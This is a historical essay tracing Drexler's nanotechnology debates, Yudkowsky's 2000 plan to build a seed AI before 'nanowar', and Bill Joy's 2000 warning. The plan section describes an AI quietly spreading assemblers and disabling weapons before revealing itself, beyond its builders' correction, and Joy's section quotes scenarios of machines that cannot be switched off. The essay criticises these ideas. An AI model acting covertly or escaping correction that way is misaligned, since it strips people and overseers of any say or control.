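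Drexler gave a clearer reason for pressing on in an afterword to his book, where he argued that an early start would mean slower progress and more time for debate. This makes sense if computers and chemistry keep improving whether or not anyone works on assemblers. Suppose, with invented dates, that a project begun in 1990 with poor tools would take 30 years, and one begun in 2010 with good tools would take ten. Both finish in 2020, but the early start gives the public twenty more years to watch the technology develop. If the later project would take twenty years instead, waiting delays the danger until 2030. The choice is then much harder, because it depends on whether people use time better when they can already see part of what is coming. The atomic scientists' experience suggests that a visible danger gets attention, though not necessarily agreement on what to do.

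### The Foresight Institute

In 1986 Drexler and Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, to prepare society for nanotechnology. Like Rabinowitch, they hoped that informed people would act sensibly, but they were trying to inform people decades in advance. About 150 people came to the institute's first conference in October 1989, according to MIT Technology Review, and more than half of the talks dealt with policy, social effects, computing theory or Drexler's own proposals.

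The institute also tried to turn his warnings into rules. In guidelines it drew up from 1999, it told developers not to build replicators that could copy themselves in a natural environment. The guidelines were voluntary, and nobody could yet build such replicators.

By November 1998 the conference had about 300 registered participants, including more than 120 from universities and government laboratories, and its main speaker was a Nobel laureate. Most of these scientists had come to hear about carbon tubes and molecular wires. Drexler attacked his critics in his lunchtime speech and complained that nobody was doing serious research on his version of nanotechnology. The institute's close ties with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, also did not help him win over the scientists.

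### The chemists' objections

For years the public heard much more about what nanotechnology would do than about whether it could work. In the summer of 1990 the editor Kevin Kelly introduced a debate in *Whole Earth Review* by remarking that nanotechnology had received no public technical criticism. For *Critique of Nanotechnology*, the journalist Simson Garfinkel (1990) had asked chemists at MIT about Drexler's designs. They told him that molecules are not like the wooden sticks and balls of a model kit.

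Robert Silbey, a chemistry professor, objected that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like rigid gears and levers. Drexler had argued in 1981 that these vibrations were small compared with the distance between atoms. Whether he was right depends on how stiff the machine is. Heat makes the tip of an arm wander by about

*σ* = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*k*<sub>s</sub>)

where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and *k*<sub>s</sub> the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. An arm a hundred times softer wanders by 0.2 nanometres and could easily put an atom in the wrong place. So Silbey's objection is serious for floppy molecules and much less so for something as stiff as diamond. Drexler worked out designs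 of the stiffer kind in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992).

Garfinkel also doubted that a robot arm could let go of an atom it had picked up, because a single atom is so reactive that it sticks to almost anything, and detaching it might take more energy than the machine had. Drexler replied that assemblers would generally not handle single atoms. They would bring reactive groups of atoms together with a precision of a tenth of a nanometre, and each reaction would add one or several atoms to the object. He conceded that his earlier language might have suggested otherwise. He also wrote that single chemical bonds are too weak and elastic to serve as bearings for those gears, although he had said in *Engines of Creation* that a part could turn smoothly on one.

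These corrections show that he had been too confident about untested details, but they do not refute the general idea. Another MIT chemist, Rick Danheiser, thought that some of the structures Drexler had drawn could not exist. But because the enthusiasts were making chemistry glamorous, he was reluctant to "puncture their balloon".

Richard Smalley was more critical. He had won a Nobel Prize for helping to discover ball-shaped carbon molecules, and had once given copies of Drexler's books to decision-makers at his university. Toumey suggests that Smalley's interest in *Engines of Creation* led to the prize, but his team had found the molecules in 1985, the year before the book came out. In 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so there would not be room for all the fingers needed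 to control a reaction, and the atoms they held would stick to them.

Smalley and Drexler continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler answered that a ribosome builds complicated molecules without fingers. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon. He asked what chemistry a dry assembler would use instead. Drexler described a factory where machines would press reactive molecules together in a controlled position, but he could not point to a working example.

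Neither Drexler nor Smalley settled the matter. If Smalley meant that nobody can place single atoms mechanically, he overstated his case. In 1990 two IBM researchers spelled "IBM" with xenon atoms, and in 2003 a Japanese group used a microscope tip to remove a silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place. But moving one atom at a time with a large laboratory instrument falls far short of making a small machine that can copy itself. Smalley's question about chemistry was fair, and computer calculations could answer only part of it.

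Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his supporters of frightening children. Because he thought assemblers were impossible, the complaint was odd unless he was worried about the effects of the fear itself.

### Factories without free-living replicators

By then the fear had spread well beyond Drexler's readers. In 2000 Bill Joy, a leading computer scientist, drew on Drexler's book in a widely read warning. Michael Crichton used the idea in his 2002 novel *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny flying robots infect people, according to University of Toronto Magazine.

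In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that molecular manufacturing did not require replicators that could survive in the wild. A factory could hold its molecular machines in fixed positions, supply them with purified chemicals and control them from outside, and none of them could move about or gather its own materials. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes such a factory as a device about the size of a microwave oven.

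Such a factory would also be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler concluded that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering a runaway replicator would require. In *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news release about the paper, he and Phoenix still accept that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. But someone who wanted to kill everyone would have a reason to build them, even if no manufacturer did.

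Phoenix and Drexler therefore wrote that governments could and should prohibit such machines. Drexler had argued in 1986 that a ban on assemblers would fail because they were too useful for everyone to give up. A free-living replicator has few legitimate uses, so a ban on it would be easier to maintain, though inspectors would still have trouble finding a secret laboratory.

The danger from states remained because one factory could still make another, and their number could keep doubling, as the word "exponential" in the paper's title implies. A government could use them to produce weapons as fast as it could supply materials. Phoenix and Drexler thought military competition was a greater problem than grey goo, which had been Drexler's view all along.

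### Funding and reputation

Drexler told an interviewer in 2004 that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He thought the scare had distracted people from arms competition, and it had also damaged his standing with the scientists he needed. The Foresight Institute, which had every motive to defend him, called his picture of unstoppable artificial microbes "a major impediment" to many scientists taking his proposal seriously. These scientists did not want to be blamed for a danger they considered impossible.

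The US government had meanwhile begun to spend heavily on nanotechnology, after President Clinton announced a national programme in January 2000. One contributor to *The New Atlantis* thinks members of Congress had Drexler's version in mind when they voted for the money. Most of it went to chemistry, materials and electronics on a very small scale. In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) blamed a coalition of researchers who had adopted the fashionable word but distrusted the original vision, and who feared that public worry about its dangers would threaten their funding. The Foresight Institute accused Smalley of the same motive.

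It is plausible that researchers wanted to keep a frightening idea from threatening their funding, but the accusation comes from the losing side. Chemists had technical doubts in 1990, long before there was a national programme to protect. George Whitesides of Harvard told MIT Technology Review in 1999 that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, declined as scientists learned more about building at this scale. Fear probably made it easier for researchers to dismiss Drexler, but they also had technical reasons.

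In October 2004, *The incredible shrinking man* (Regis, 2004) described Drexler, who had made nanotechnology famous, as an "industry outcast". Two years later, a committee of the US National Research Council examined molecular manufacturing. According to Drexler's summary, which The New Atlantis considers fair, the committee found that the analysis rested on accepted science, but that only experiments could show whether the technology would work. It thought such research deserved support.

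## The plan to build AI before nanotechnology, 1996–2000

Drexler wanted democracies to build assemblers first and use their lead to prepare defences. In the late 1990s some of his readers came to think this would fail, because they believed nobody could defend against nanotechnological weapons. They argued about it on the e-mail list of the extropians, a transhumanist group formed in California in the late 1980s. One of the pessimists was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer born in 1979. He concluded that people had to build a superhuman AI before anyone fought a war using nanotechnology, and he published a plan for doing so, with dates and a budget.

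### Attack and defence on the extropian list

The optimists thought defence would be manageable. Yudkowsky later recalled that some of them talked about unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He answered that diamond cannot withstand a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had held the advantage over defenders since 1945. He also did not expect people to do better with programmable matter than they had with computer networks, which they had failed to secure even though they can observe and control every one and zero in them.

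The comparison with computers supports him only up to a point. To kill the whole species, a weapon has to succeed everywhere. Attackers break into networks every day, but no attack has disabled every computer in the world, partly because the machines run different software and some are not connected to any network.

In January 1999 another member of the list, Billy Brown, defended the Foresight Institute, whose staff had thought hard about preventing grey goo. Yudkowsky (1999), in a reply headed "Re: Major Technologies", called active shields "a pipe dream". He accepted that they might stop assemblers that had merely gone wrong, but he expected "military red goo", replicators designed as weapons, to beat them every time. This is plausible if the designer knows how the shields work, because he can then keep improving the weapon until it gets past them.

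If defence failed, countries might still deter one another, as they had with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky thought that deterrence would fail too, and gave four reasons:

- Nanotechnology would be far more destructive than nuclear weapons.
- A country could develop it with less visible preparation, so its rivals would have less warning.
- It would be better suited to a first strike. Deterrence depends on each side expecting to be able to hit back after an attack.
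- A country would gain more by using it.

He expected that a nuclear power which felt threatened by a rival's nanotechnology might decide to strike first with the weapons it already had.

Most of this agrees with a paper he called the only "halfway sane analysis" he had seen, "Nanotechnology and International Security" by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. In the abstract, Gubrud argued that automated military production would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. Factories that keep doubling turn a short head start into a huge lead, as Drexler had seen, so neither side could safely let the other start first. Once both had rearmed, their forces would be in close contact at sea and in space, and whichever side fired first would have an advantage. Gubrud thought the danger would be greatest while the new technologies were emerging, when arsenals would be secret,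 untested and changing quickly, and older weapons might suddenly become vulnerable.

Tom McCarthy gave economic reasons for the same worry in his essay "Molecular Nanotechnology and the World System". Countries that could make everything at home would trade less, and so would lose less by going to war. If they could also rebuild a ruined factory quickly, an enemy would gain little by bombing it and might attack the population instead.

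These are good reasons to fear a terrible war, but they do not show that it would cause extinction. A commenter called steven, writing under Yudkowsky's 2008 account of the debate, pointed out that a successful first strike should leave the winners alive. To kill everyone, the war would have to destroy them too, perhaps because both sides struck at once, or because the weapons kept copying themselves after their owners lost control of them. Yudkowsky thought it likely that most people would be casualties, but saw only "a significant probability" that humanity would die out. He did not estimate the probability of extinction separately.

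Another commenter, Lara Foster, doubted that the first disaster would be so large. She thought a device would more likely get loose, poison a water supply and kill several thousand people, after which governments would regulate the technology heavily. A reader called Zubon replied with a faster version of Drexler's doubling calculation, in which the machines multiplied too quickly for governments to regulate anything. But the calculation applies only to machines that can feed on almost anything. Engineers would probably build many weaker devices first, and an accident with one of them could provide the warning Foster expected.

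### A new reason for the same plan

Yudkowsky had wanted to hasten AI before he worried about any of this. In 1996 he published an essay online called "Staring into the Singularity", which began from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. If AIs with the abilities of human researchers did the work of speeding up computers, their first doubling in speed would take two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so on this reasoning their speed would grow without limit within four years. The argument assumes that only thinking time holds up research, but designers who think a thousand times faster still have to wait for someone to build the chip factory.

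He hoped that a superhuman mind would end suffering and death. About 150,000 people die every day, and he took it for granted that these deaths would stop.

In 2008 Yudkowsky explained why extinction had not troubled him at first. At nine he had read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered people who feared overpopulation and nuclear power. He came to see history as a struggle between scientists and those who opposed vaccination, anaesthetics and steam engines. When anyone told him that technology had risks as well as benefits, he suspected them of seeking applause or of wanting to regulate it out of existence. He was cautious about his own life and reluctant to learn to drive, but acted as if the future could not be lost.

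The nanotechnology debate changed this in 1997 or 1998. He joined it because he thought fellow enthusiasts were saying foolish things about how easy the technology would be to manage. While arguing, he first noticed that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at risk. He concluded that he must have been too attached to the benefits he expected, and had "flinched away from the thought of human extinction". He then decided to go "full steam ahead on AI", as he had always meant to, but now with the aim of building it before nanotechnology.

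He wrote this account ten years later, when he considered the plan a mistake, and he may have made his younger self look more careless than he was. But his messages from 1999 confirm its main point. In them he argued that humanity would probably die without a superhuman AI, and very soon.

People should be suspicious of a conclusion they still hold after losing their original reason for it, although they may find a good new reason. In this case, oddly, discovering that humanity could go extinct made Yudkowsky less willing to slow down. When he wanted AI in order to stop people dying, a year's delay meant about 55 million deaths, or a little under 1% of the 6 billion people then alive. Counting only those people, a year of extra safety work would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point. Once he believed in a race between AI and nanotechnology,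 the same year might allow a nanowar to happen first and kill everyone.

### Success, failure and the deadline

Yudkowsky (2000) announced his plan to the extropians on 1 January 2000, in a message headed "SITE: The Plan to Singularity". The plan was about 400 kilobytes long, and he described it as the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the singularity.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined the goal to fit the race against disaster. Vinge had used "singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky's followers, who called themselves Singularitarians, would succeed if at least one greater-than-human intelligence existed "with enough power to prevent catastrophe" and take the next step into the future. They would fail if any event sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. Yudkowsky thought a war that killed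 billions would probably count as "at least a partial failure", since most Singularitarians wanted to share the outcome with as many people as possible.

Under these definitions, if an AI killed every human and survived, the outcome would not be a failure, because the solar system would still contain intelligent life. It might even count as a success. Under Bostrom's later definition, it would still be a disaster if intelligent life lost most of its potential as a result.

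To find the deadline, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if the world carried on as it was. He called these dates "Current Rate No Singularity", or CRNS.

| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 50% chance by 2010 or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Devices that join minds closely to computers | 2020 |
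| People modified as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading, the copying of a mind into a computer | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

Each date in the table is an estimate of when a technology would arrive if none of the others arrived first. The dates do not predict the order of events, because whichever technology came first would bring the others closer.

Yudkowsky started from Drexler's estimate, quoted in *Wired* in 1995, that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. He combined the guesses of several experts into a range, with a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a midpoint of 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and large investments. He therefore wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

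According to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) of his latest book, Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He was less definite in the plan, where he thought it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would both develop more slowly, but that nobody could count on having until 2020. This is reasonable, since anyone who wants to be safe has to prepare for an early danger as well as the most likely one. But rushing to prepare makes sense only if the rush is not itself very dangerous.

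The dates were also less reliable than they look in a table. In August 1999 another member of the list, who posted as den Otter, checked the paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle that Yudkowsky had cited for uploading in 2040, and found no such date in it. Merkle had written that with 10 to 20 years of further progress, a billion dollars and specially designed hardware, people could work out the structure of a human brain. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, agreed that the date was not there. He also noticed that Merkle was describing a wiring diagram, not the transfer of a living mind, and thought he must have seen the date somewhere else. Five months later he still used 2040 in the plan.

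### Why AI looked easier to hurry

On these figures, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology, and uploading about thirty years after it. Yudkowsky had given similar dates in a message of March 1999, which den Otter (1999) quoted in the reply "Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)". Yudkowsky thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a superhuman AI, and he expected a nanowar before 2015. His most optimistic estimate for the success of his own project was 2006, but he thought a nanowar could come as early as 2003. He put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30%, "probably less". He therefore needed a technology that money and effort could bring forward by a decade.

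Yudkowsky argued that uploading was a poor candidate because it needed either nanotechnology, which would defeat the purpose, or a huge laboratory that nobody could hide from a hostile government. Surgery to improve a living brain needed a hospital and imaging equipment. AI needed programmers and computers, so thousands of people could work on it from home and, if a government banned the work, continue in secret over the internet.

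Yudkowsky wanted to use this advantage by creating an entire industry. The plan had roughly these stages:

1. Volunteers develop a new programming language, Flare, and a basic AI architecture, Aicore, whose source code anyone may use and improve.
2. Companies adopt them because they make it cheaper to write and correct software. He estimated that this would take at least four years.
3. The AIs learn to understand and rewrite programs, including their own.
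4. A research team turns the best version into a seed AI called Elisson, which starts below human level and redesigns itself until it surpasses people.
5. The team quietly rents a supercomputer and runs what he called the Last Program.

He thought $100,000 would be enough to start, with another $200,000 in reserve to keep two programmers working for three years. Beating the "nanowar deadline" might require between $100 million and $1 billion.

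Programming is easier to fund than brain surgery, but funding does not reliably produce ideas, and nobody knew how to design a seed AI. Yudkowsky admitted that doing so would take more genius than any earlier breakthrough. He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who had joked that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky's best evidence that it could be done was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had discovered useful strategies in games and in chip design. He considered it the only real attempt anyone had made to build a mind, so there was no long record of failure, but also almost no record from which to estimate how long success would take. Uploading would need extraordinary equipment but not a new design for a mind, because it would copy a brain that already works.

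An even more serious difficulty is that cheaper software might also speed up the development of nanoweapons. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not predict how these weapons would develop, partly because he did not know how long it would take to write the software for each kind. If software was one of the obstacles, an industry that made programming faster for everybody would help weapon designers too. The plan also called for steady demand for faster chips, which are useful for designing molecular machines. Hurrying AI helps only if it brings AI forward by more than it brings nanoweapons forward, and Yudkowsky did not estimate the difference.

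Giving the architecture away carried another risk. One of Yudkowsky's rules was to assume that in any large group, at least one person will take the action you fear. If thousands of programmers had most of a seed AI on their computers, a careless one might finish it first. Yudkowsky thought that widespread AI could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology, but he judged that suppressing a technology only causes more damage. He chose not to list in public the details of what might go wrong.

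### Choosing between two futures

Yudkowsky used the word "navigation" for the skill of choosing between possible futures. He preferred to ask how much an action would change the probability of each outcome, rather than whether a technology was good or bad. For example, he compared two actions. The first had a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to a singularity. For the second, the chances were 20% and 45%.

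The second action makes disaster much less likely and success slightly less likely. Choosing between the two actions requires multiplying the probability of each future by its value and adding the results. Yudkowsky did not give any values, so let extinction in a nanowar be worth 0, a singularity be worth 1, and a future in which neither has happened be worth *v*. The probability that neither has happened is 20% for the first action and 35% for the second.

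- Action 1 is worth 0.50 + 0.20*v*.
- Action 2 is worth 0.45 + 0.35*v*.

Action 2 is better by 0.15*v* − 0.05, so it is the better choice only if *v* is more than one third. Someone who thinks that ordinary human life could go on happily for centuries will give *v* a high value and choose action 2, the safer one. Yudkowsky thought that life as we know it would end either when people blew themselves up or when they invented better minds. On that view, an undecided future is worth only the chance that it eventually leads to a singularity. If that chance is 30%, the highest he had given humanity in March 1999, action 1 is worth 0.560 and action 2 is worth 0.555. He should then choose action 1 by a very small margin, despite its higher risk of nanowar.

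At 40% the answer reverses, with 0.58 for action 1 and 0.59 for action 2. Yudkowsky's rule was that navigation is the wrong way to decide if small changes in the assumptions change the advice. He also said that he had never done the arithmetic for a real decision, because rough comparisons were usually enough. It is doubtful that they were enough for the plan, because it depended on a ten-year gap between two technologies that nobody had built.

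The same reasoning led Yudkowsky to oppose sabotage between rival projects. Some of his readers thought that uploaded people would be kinder than AIs. He replied that even if they were right, sabotaging AI research would gain them nothing, because fighting among allies would make both kinds of singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. In August 1999 he had already ruled out attacking nanotechnology researchers. He argued that violence would drive away everyone who might help him and invite revenge on AI researchers. He also thought he could influence only the most thoughtful people in the field, so if he persuaded them to stop, others would carry on with less care.

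### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky thought he might well lose the race, so he planned for that too. He put the survival of the species first and the survival of individuals, including himself, second. He proposed survival stations in space that could support life indefinitely and hold enough people to grow into a new society. They would have to be out of the line of fire and built before military nanotechnology existed.

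By Yudkowsky's own estimates, this last condition is difficult to meet. In August 1999 he had guessed how soon each application would follow the first working nanotechnology.

| Application | Time after nanotechnology arrives |
|---|---|
| Military replicators | 3 months |
| Spaceships | 6 months |
| Shields against accidental grey goo | 1 year |
| A working colony on the Moon | 2 years |
| Uploading | 4 years |
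| Shields against military replicators | Never |

If these guesses were right, weapons would arrive before anything that could protect people from them, and nobody would have a spaceship until three months after the first attack became possible. He therefore wanted engineers to design the stations in advance so that they could start building at once. But in the same message he expected the American government to confiscate the first assemblers, and said he did not see where lunar colonies would come from.

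Den Otter preferred not to wait for nanotechnology, and in March 1999 had suggested enlarging an existing proposal for a Mars mission so that a group of people could leave before the trouble started and live away from Earth for at least ten years. Leaving early avoids the problem of timing, but a settlement that depends on supplies from Earth would not last long after a disaster there.

Yudkowsky thought a different fallback would be the most effective. Programmers would design a seed AI that was too demanding for any existing computer, and keep it ready for the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. Speed would make up for a lack of understanding, as it had for Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But chess has fixed rules and a clear test of success. The builders of a machine that reached human ability by trying enormous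 numbers of possibilities might understand it very poorly, and they would be turning it on in an emergency.

He also listed some less likely measures. Doctors might attach tiny devices to a volunteer's brain cells to try to make the volunteer clever enough to save everybody else, but machines that can work inside a living body would probably come later than weapons. People might also learn to notice their own self-deception by watching their brains on a scanner. If this made them hard to corrupt, a desperate world might trust them with power over nanotechnology, which he called "a fringe probability".

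Yudkowsky had a simpler plan for nuclear war. He thought the prospect of nanotechnology alone might cause one, but that it would probably not wipe out humanity, and that Australia might survive. He expected civilisation to lose ten to fifty years and then face the same race again, so he wanted to store what people knew about AI and computers where survivors could find it. One version of the plan was an "Australian Backup Initiative", and another was a time capsule that could last a thousand years. In January 1999 he had guessed that nanotechnology would recover sooner than the internet, so without such a store the second race might go worse than the first.

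Someone who believed that people could survive a nuclear war but not a nanowar might decide that a nuclear war was worth starting to gain time. Yudkowsky seems to have seen this danger. In the same message he asked everyone on the list "not to deliberately start a nuclear war", whatever they thought about the effects of such a war.

### Whom to tell, and how much

Yudkowsky argued openly about nanowar on the list from the start and published the plan for anyone to read. Szilard and Russell had tried to alarm the general public because they needed voters and governments to act. Yudkowsky did not try to do this, since he needed programmers and money.

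Yudkowsky therefore aimed first at people who already liked technology: rich Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, open-source programmers, and readers of science fiction and magazines such as *Wired*. He guessed that about one in a thousand people who read an article would become an active helper. Ideally, politicians would not interfere, television would not take up the subject, and people who feared technology would be "worrying about something else". He did not expect this to last, because the idea was so striking that someone else would spread it if his group did not. He wanted the public to meet a favourable version first.

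He graded audiences by how much strange technology they could hear about without alarm, on a scale of "future shock" from level 0 for the average person to level 4 for the singularity. He thought writers should try not to move readers up by more than two levels at a time. Newcomers would read an introductory article about nanotechnology and AI, and anyone who became curious would follow web links to fuller accounts that held back nothing important.

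The main rule was that writers must not lie. They could leave things out, but they could state only what they believed and appeal only to emotions they felt themselves. A reader who later learned the whole story should not feel that the introduction had deceived him. In Yudkowsky's example, a writer who believed that AIs would rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule could not calm people down by describing a group of kindly, improved humans working for the common good. The writer could, however, stay vague and let each reader imagine as much as he could bear.

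This is more honest than most publicity, but it still gains support from people who might withdraw it if they knew what they were supporting. The two pictures may contain the same hopes, as Yudkowsky thought, but a reader could reasonably welcome the first and oppose the second. He expected that most readers would never look for the fuller account, though it was available to anyone who did.

The public would also have no say when the AI was finished. Yudkowsky hoped for a "rapid, quiet" transition. The AI would design assemblers, probably within a couple of days, and these would spread unseen until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The AI would reveal itself only then. He wanted the engineers to make the important choices about the AI's goals, because he thought a vote, a government or even his own board of directors would do worse. If the United States restricted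 the work, he wanted the project to be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground.

Like Goertzel four years later, Yudkowsky ruled out lying and meant to persuade as many people as he could, but his plan did not depend on their agreement. He thought the ethical question of leaving ordinary people out was "somewhat moot", because they would hear about the singularity eventually. But hearing about a plan does not give people a say in it. The case for going ahead without them is strong if the nanowar forecast is right and the AI is safe, but if either assumption is wrong, nobody outside the project could stop it.

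### The assumption that the AI would be benign

In Yudkowsky's long description of what would happen if the seed AI succeeded, the AI always helps. It takes over the effort to save the world, protects people from one another and ends death. The nightmare he imagined for this stage was that the board of directors would lose their nerve and demand something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid robots to harm people. He thought such laws were unworkable and considered it a sign of maturity not to meddle with the AI.

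Yudkowsky had given safety some thought. The intermediate AIs were to have carefully built goal systems, and he believed he had set out most of the major precautions in an earlier design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In January 1999 he wrote that making an AI sane was mostly a matter of "not doing stupid things". He also trusted whoever knew the AI best not to do anything "blatantly suicidal". But someone who understands an AI well may still be wrong about what it will do after it has redesigned itself many times.

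Den Otter had objected that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated minds far beyond our own. He thought people might trick or avoid replicators, but a superintelligence would keep finding new ways to kill people. He concluded that a rational person should do almost anything to delay the singularity until he could become superhuman himself. This would not protect anyone else, since they would then be at den Otter's mercy.

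Yudkowsky gave several answers. In August 1999 he accepted that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, and compared the difference to that between vaporising the Earth and toasting it to charcoal. He argued that AI was different because it "can have a conscience". This is true, but an AI can also lack one, which is enough to support den Otter's objection.

In the March message he had also tried to shift the burden of proof by asking whether his opponents were utterly certain that morality is subjective, that their own morality was correct, that AIs would kill them, and that superhuman people would be their friends. Nobody can be certain of all four claims, but a 20% chance that an AI would kill everyone is a good reason to hesitate, even for someone who is unsure about the nature of morality and does not trust superhuman people either. If morality is objective, a superhuman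 mind might well discover it, but it would act morally only if it also cared about morality.

His third answer dealt with people who might misuse AI. Yudkowsky expected AI to jump suddenly from below human intelligence to far above it. With luck, the early versions would be too stupid to be a threat, the final ones would be too clever to control, and the ones in between would not last long enough to cause trouble. He based this expectation on *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), which he had subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses". Such a jump might keep the AI out of the hands of an army, but it would also prevent its builders from correcting it, so everything would depend on the AI's initial goals.

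In the same message, he wondered whether he was being as naive about AI as he thought the nanotechnologists were about weapons. He wrote that perhaps any technology capable of saving the world would be "capable of blowing it up two years earlier".

The plan might still make sense despite this doubt if nanowar was as likely as he believed. Suppose that an AI built slowly would be safe but had only a 30% chance of arriving in time. Hurrying would double that chance to 60%, but the hurried AI would kill everyone with probability *q*. Humanity would then survive with probability 0.6(1 − *q*), which is better than 30% as long as *q* is below 50%. Hurrying could therefore be the better choice even if the AI was very dangerous. But if the slow AI had a 90% chance of arriving in time, and hurrying raised this only to 95%, it would improve humanity's odds only if *q* was below about 5%. These figures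 are invented, except the 30%, which comes from his March estimate. The case for a risky AI thus depended heavily on his forecast about nanotechnology, and in 2000 nobody had built an assembler or knew how to.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which the plan had called for. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, large parts of the plan were already marked obsolete on 1 September. Yudkowsky now thought that a seed AI would need fewer resources than he had supposed, so a small private team could build it without first creating an industry. A small team reduced the risk that a careless volunteer would finish the AI, but it also left fewer people who might notice a mistake. He gave up the race itself only after he had changed his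 mind about whether the AI would be kind.

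## Bill Joy's and Martin Rees's public warnings, 2000–2003

Yudkowsky had hoped that *Wired* readers would hear about superhuman AI from its supporters before anyone frightened them about it. Ten weeks after he announced his plan, the magazine's April 2000 issue went on sale with a cover story by Bill Joy, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species", and that people should give up the most dangerous parts of all three.

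Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix and had worked on the programming language Java. Karin (2000) pointed out in a reply that he had also co-chaired the US president's advisory committee on information technology. His career supported his statement that he was "not a Luddite".

### What led Joy to write

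Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he sat in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle during a technology conference. The inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them and argued that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

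The passage that troubled Joy most described a world in which machines do everything better than people. In one version, people let the machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until turning them off "would amount to suicide". In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. It might then kill everybody else, persuade them to have fewer children until they died out, or keep them like domestic animals. Joy did not learn until he turned the page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter. He considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but he "saw some merit" in the reasoning.

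Joy found a similar argument in *Robot*, by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robotic industries would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He added that governments could tax the robots' output and use the revenue to support people, perhaps for a long while.

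Joy showed these passages to his friends. The computer designer Danny Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, much as Haldane had said of artificial wombs.

Joy had known about the dangers of nanotechnology for much longer. He had read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, mostly with pleasure, and in 1989 he told the Foresight Institute's first conference that scientists had to worry about the ethics of their work. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he went back to software. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler and was dismayed at how little he remembered of the warnings. He now thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years.

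Hasslacher's news was a better reason to expect faster computers than to expect assemblers, since a circuit made of molecules cannot build anything. Joy had thought chips would stop improving in about 2010. With molecular circuits, he expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which is 20 doublings at one every 18 months. But manufacturers kept using silicon.

Joy now thought he might be making tools for building "the technology that may replace our species". He had struggled for decades to make software reliable, and doubted that people would do better with something far more complicated. He kept working, but wrote that if he came to believe that more reliable software made the world more dangerous, he would be morally obliged to stop.

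### Weapons that copy themselves

Joy contrasted the three new technologies with the weapons of mass destruction of the twentieth century.

| | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics |
|---|---|---|
| What a builder needs | Rare materials, protected information or large plants | Mainly knowledge |
| Who develops them | Mostly governments, for military use | Mostly companies, for sale |
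| What limits the damage | A bomb explodes only once | The product can copy itself |

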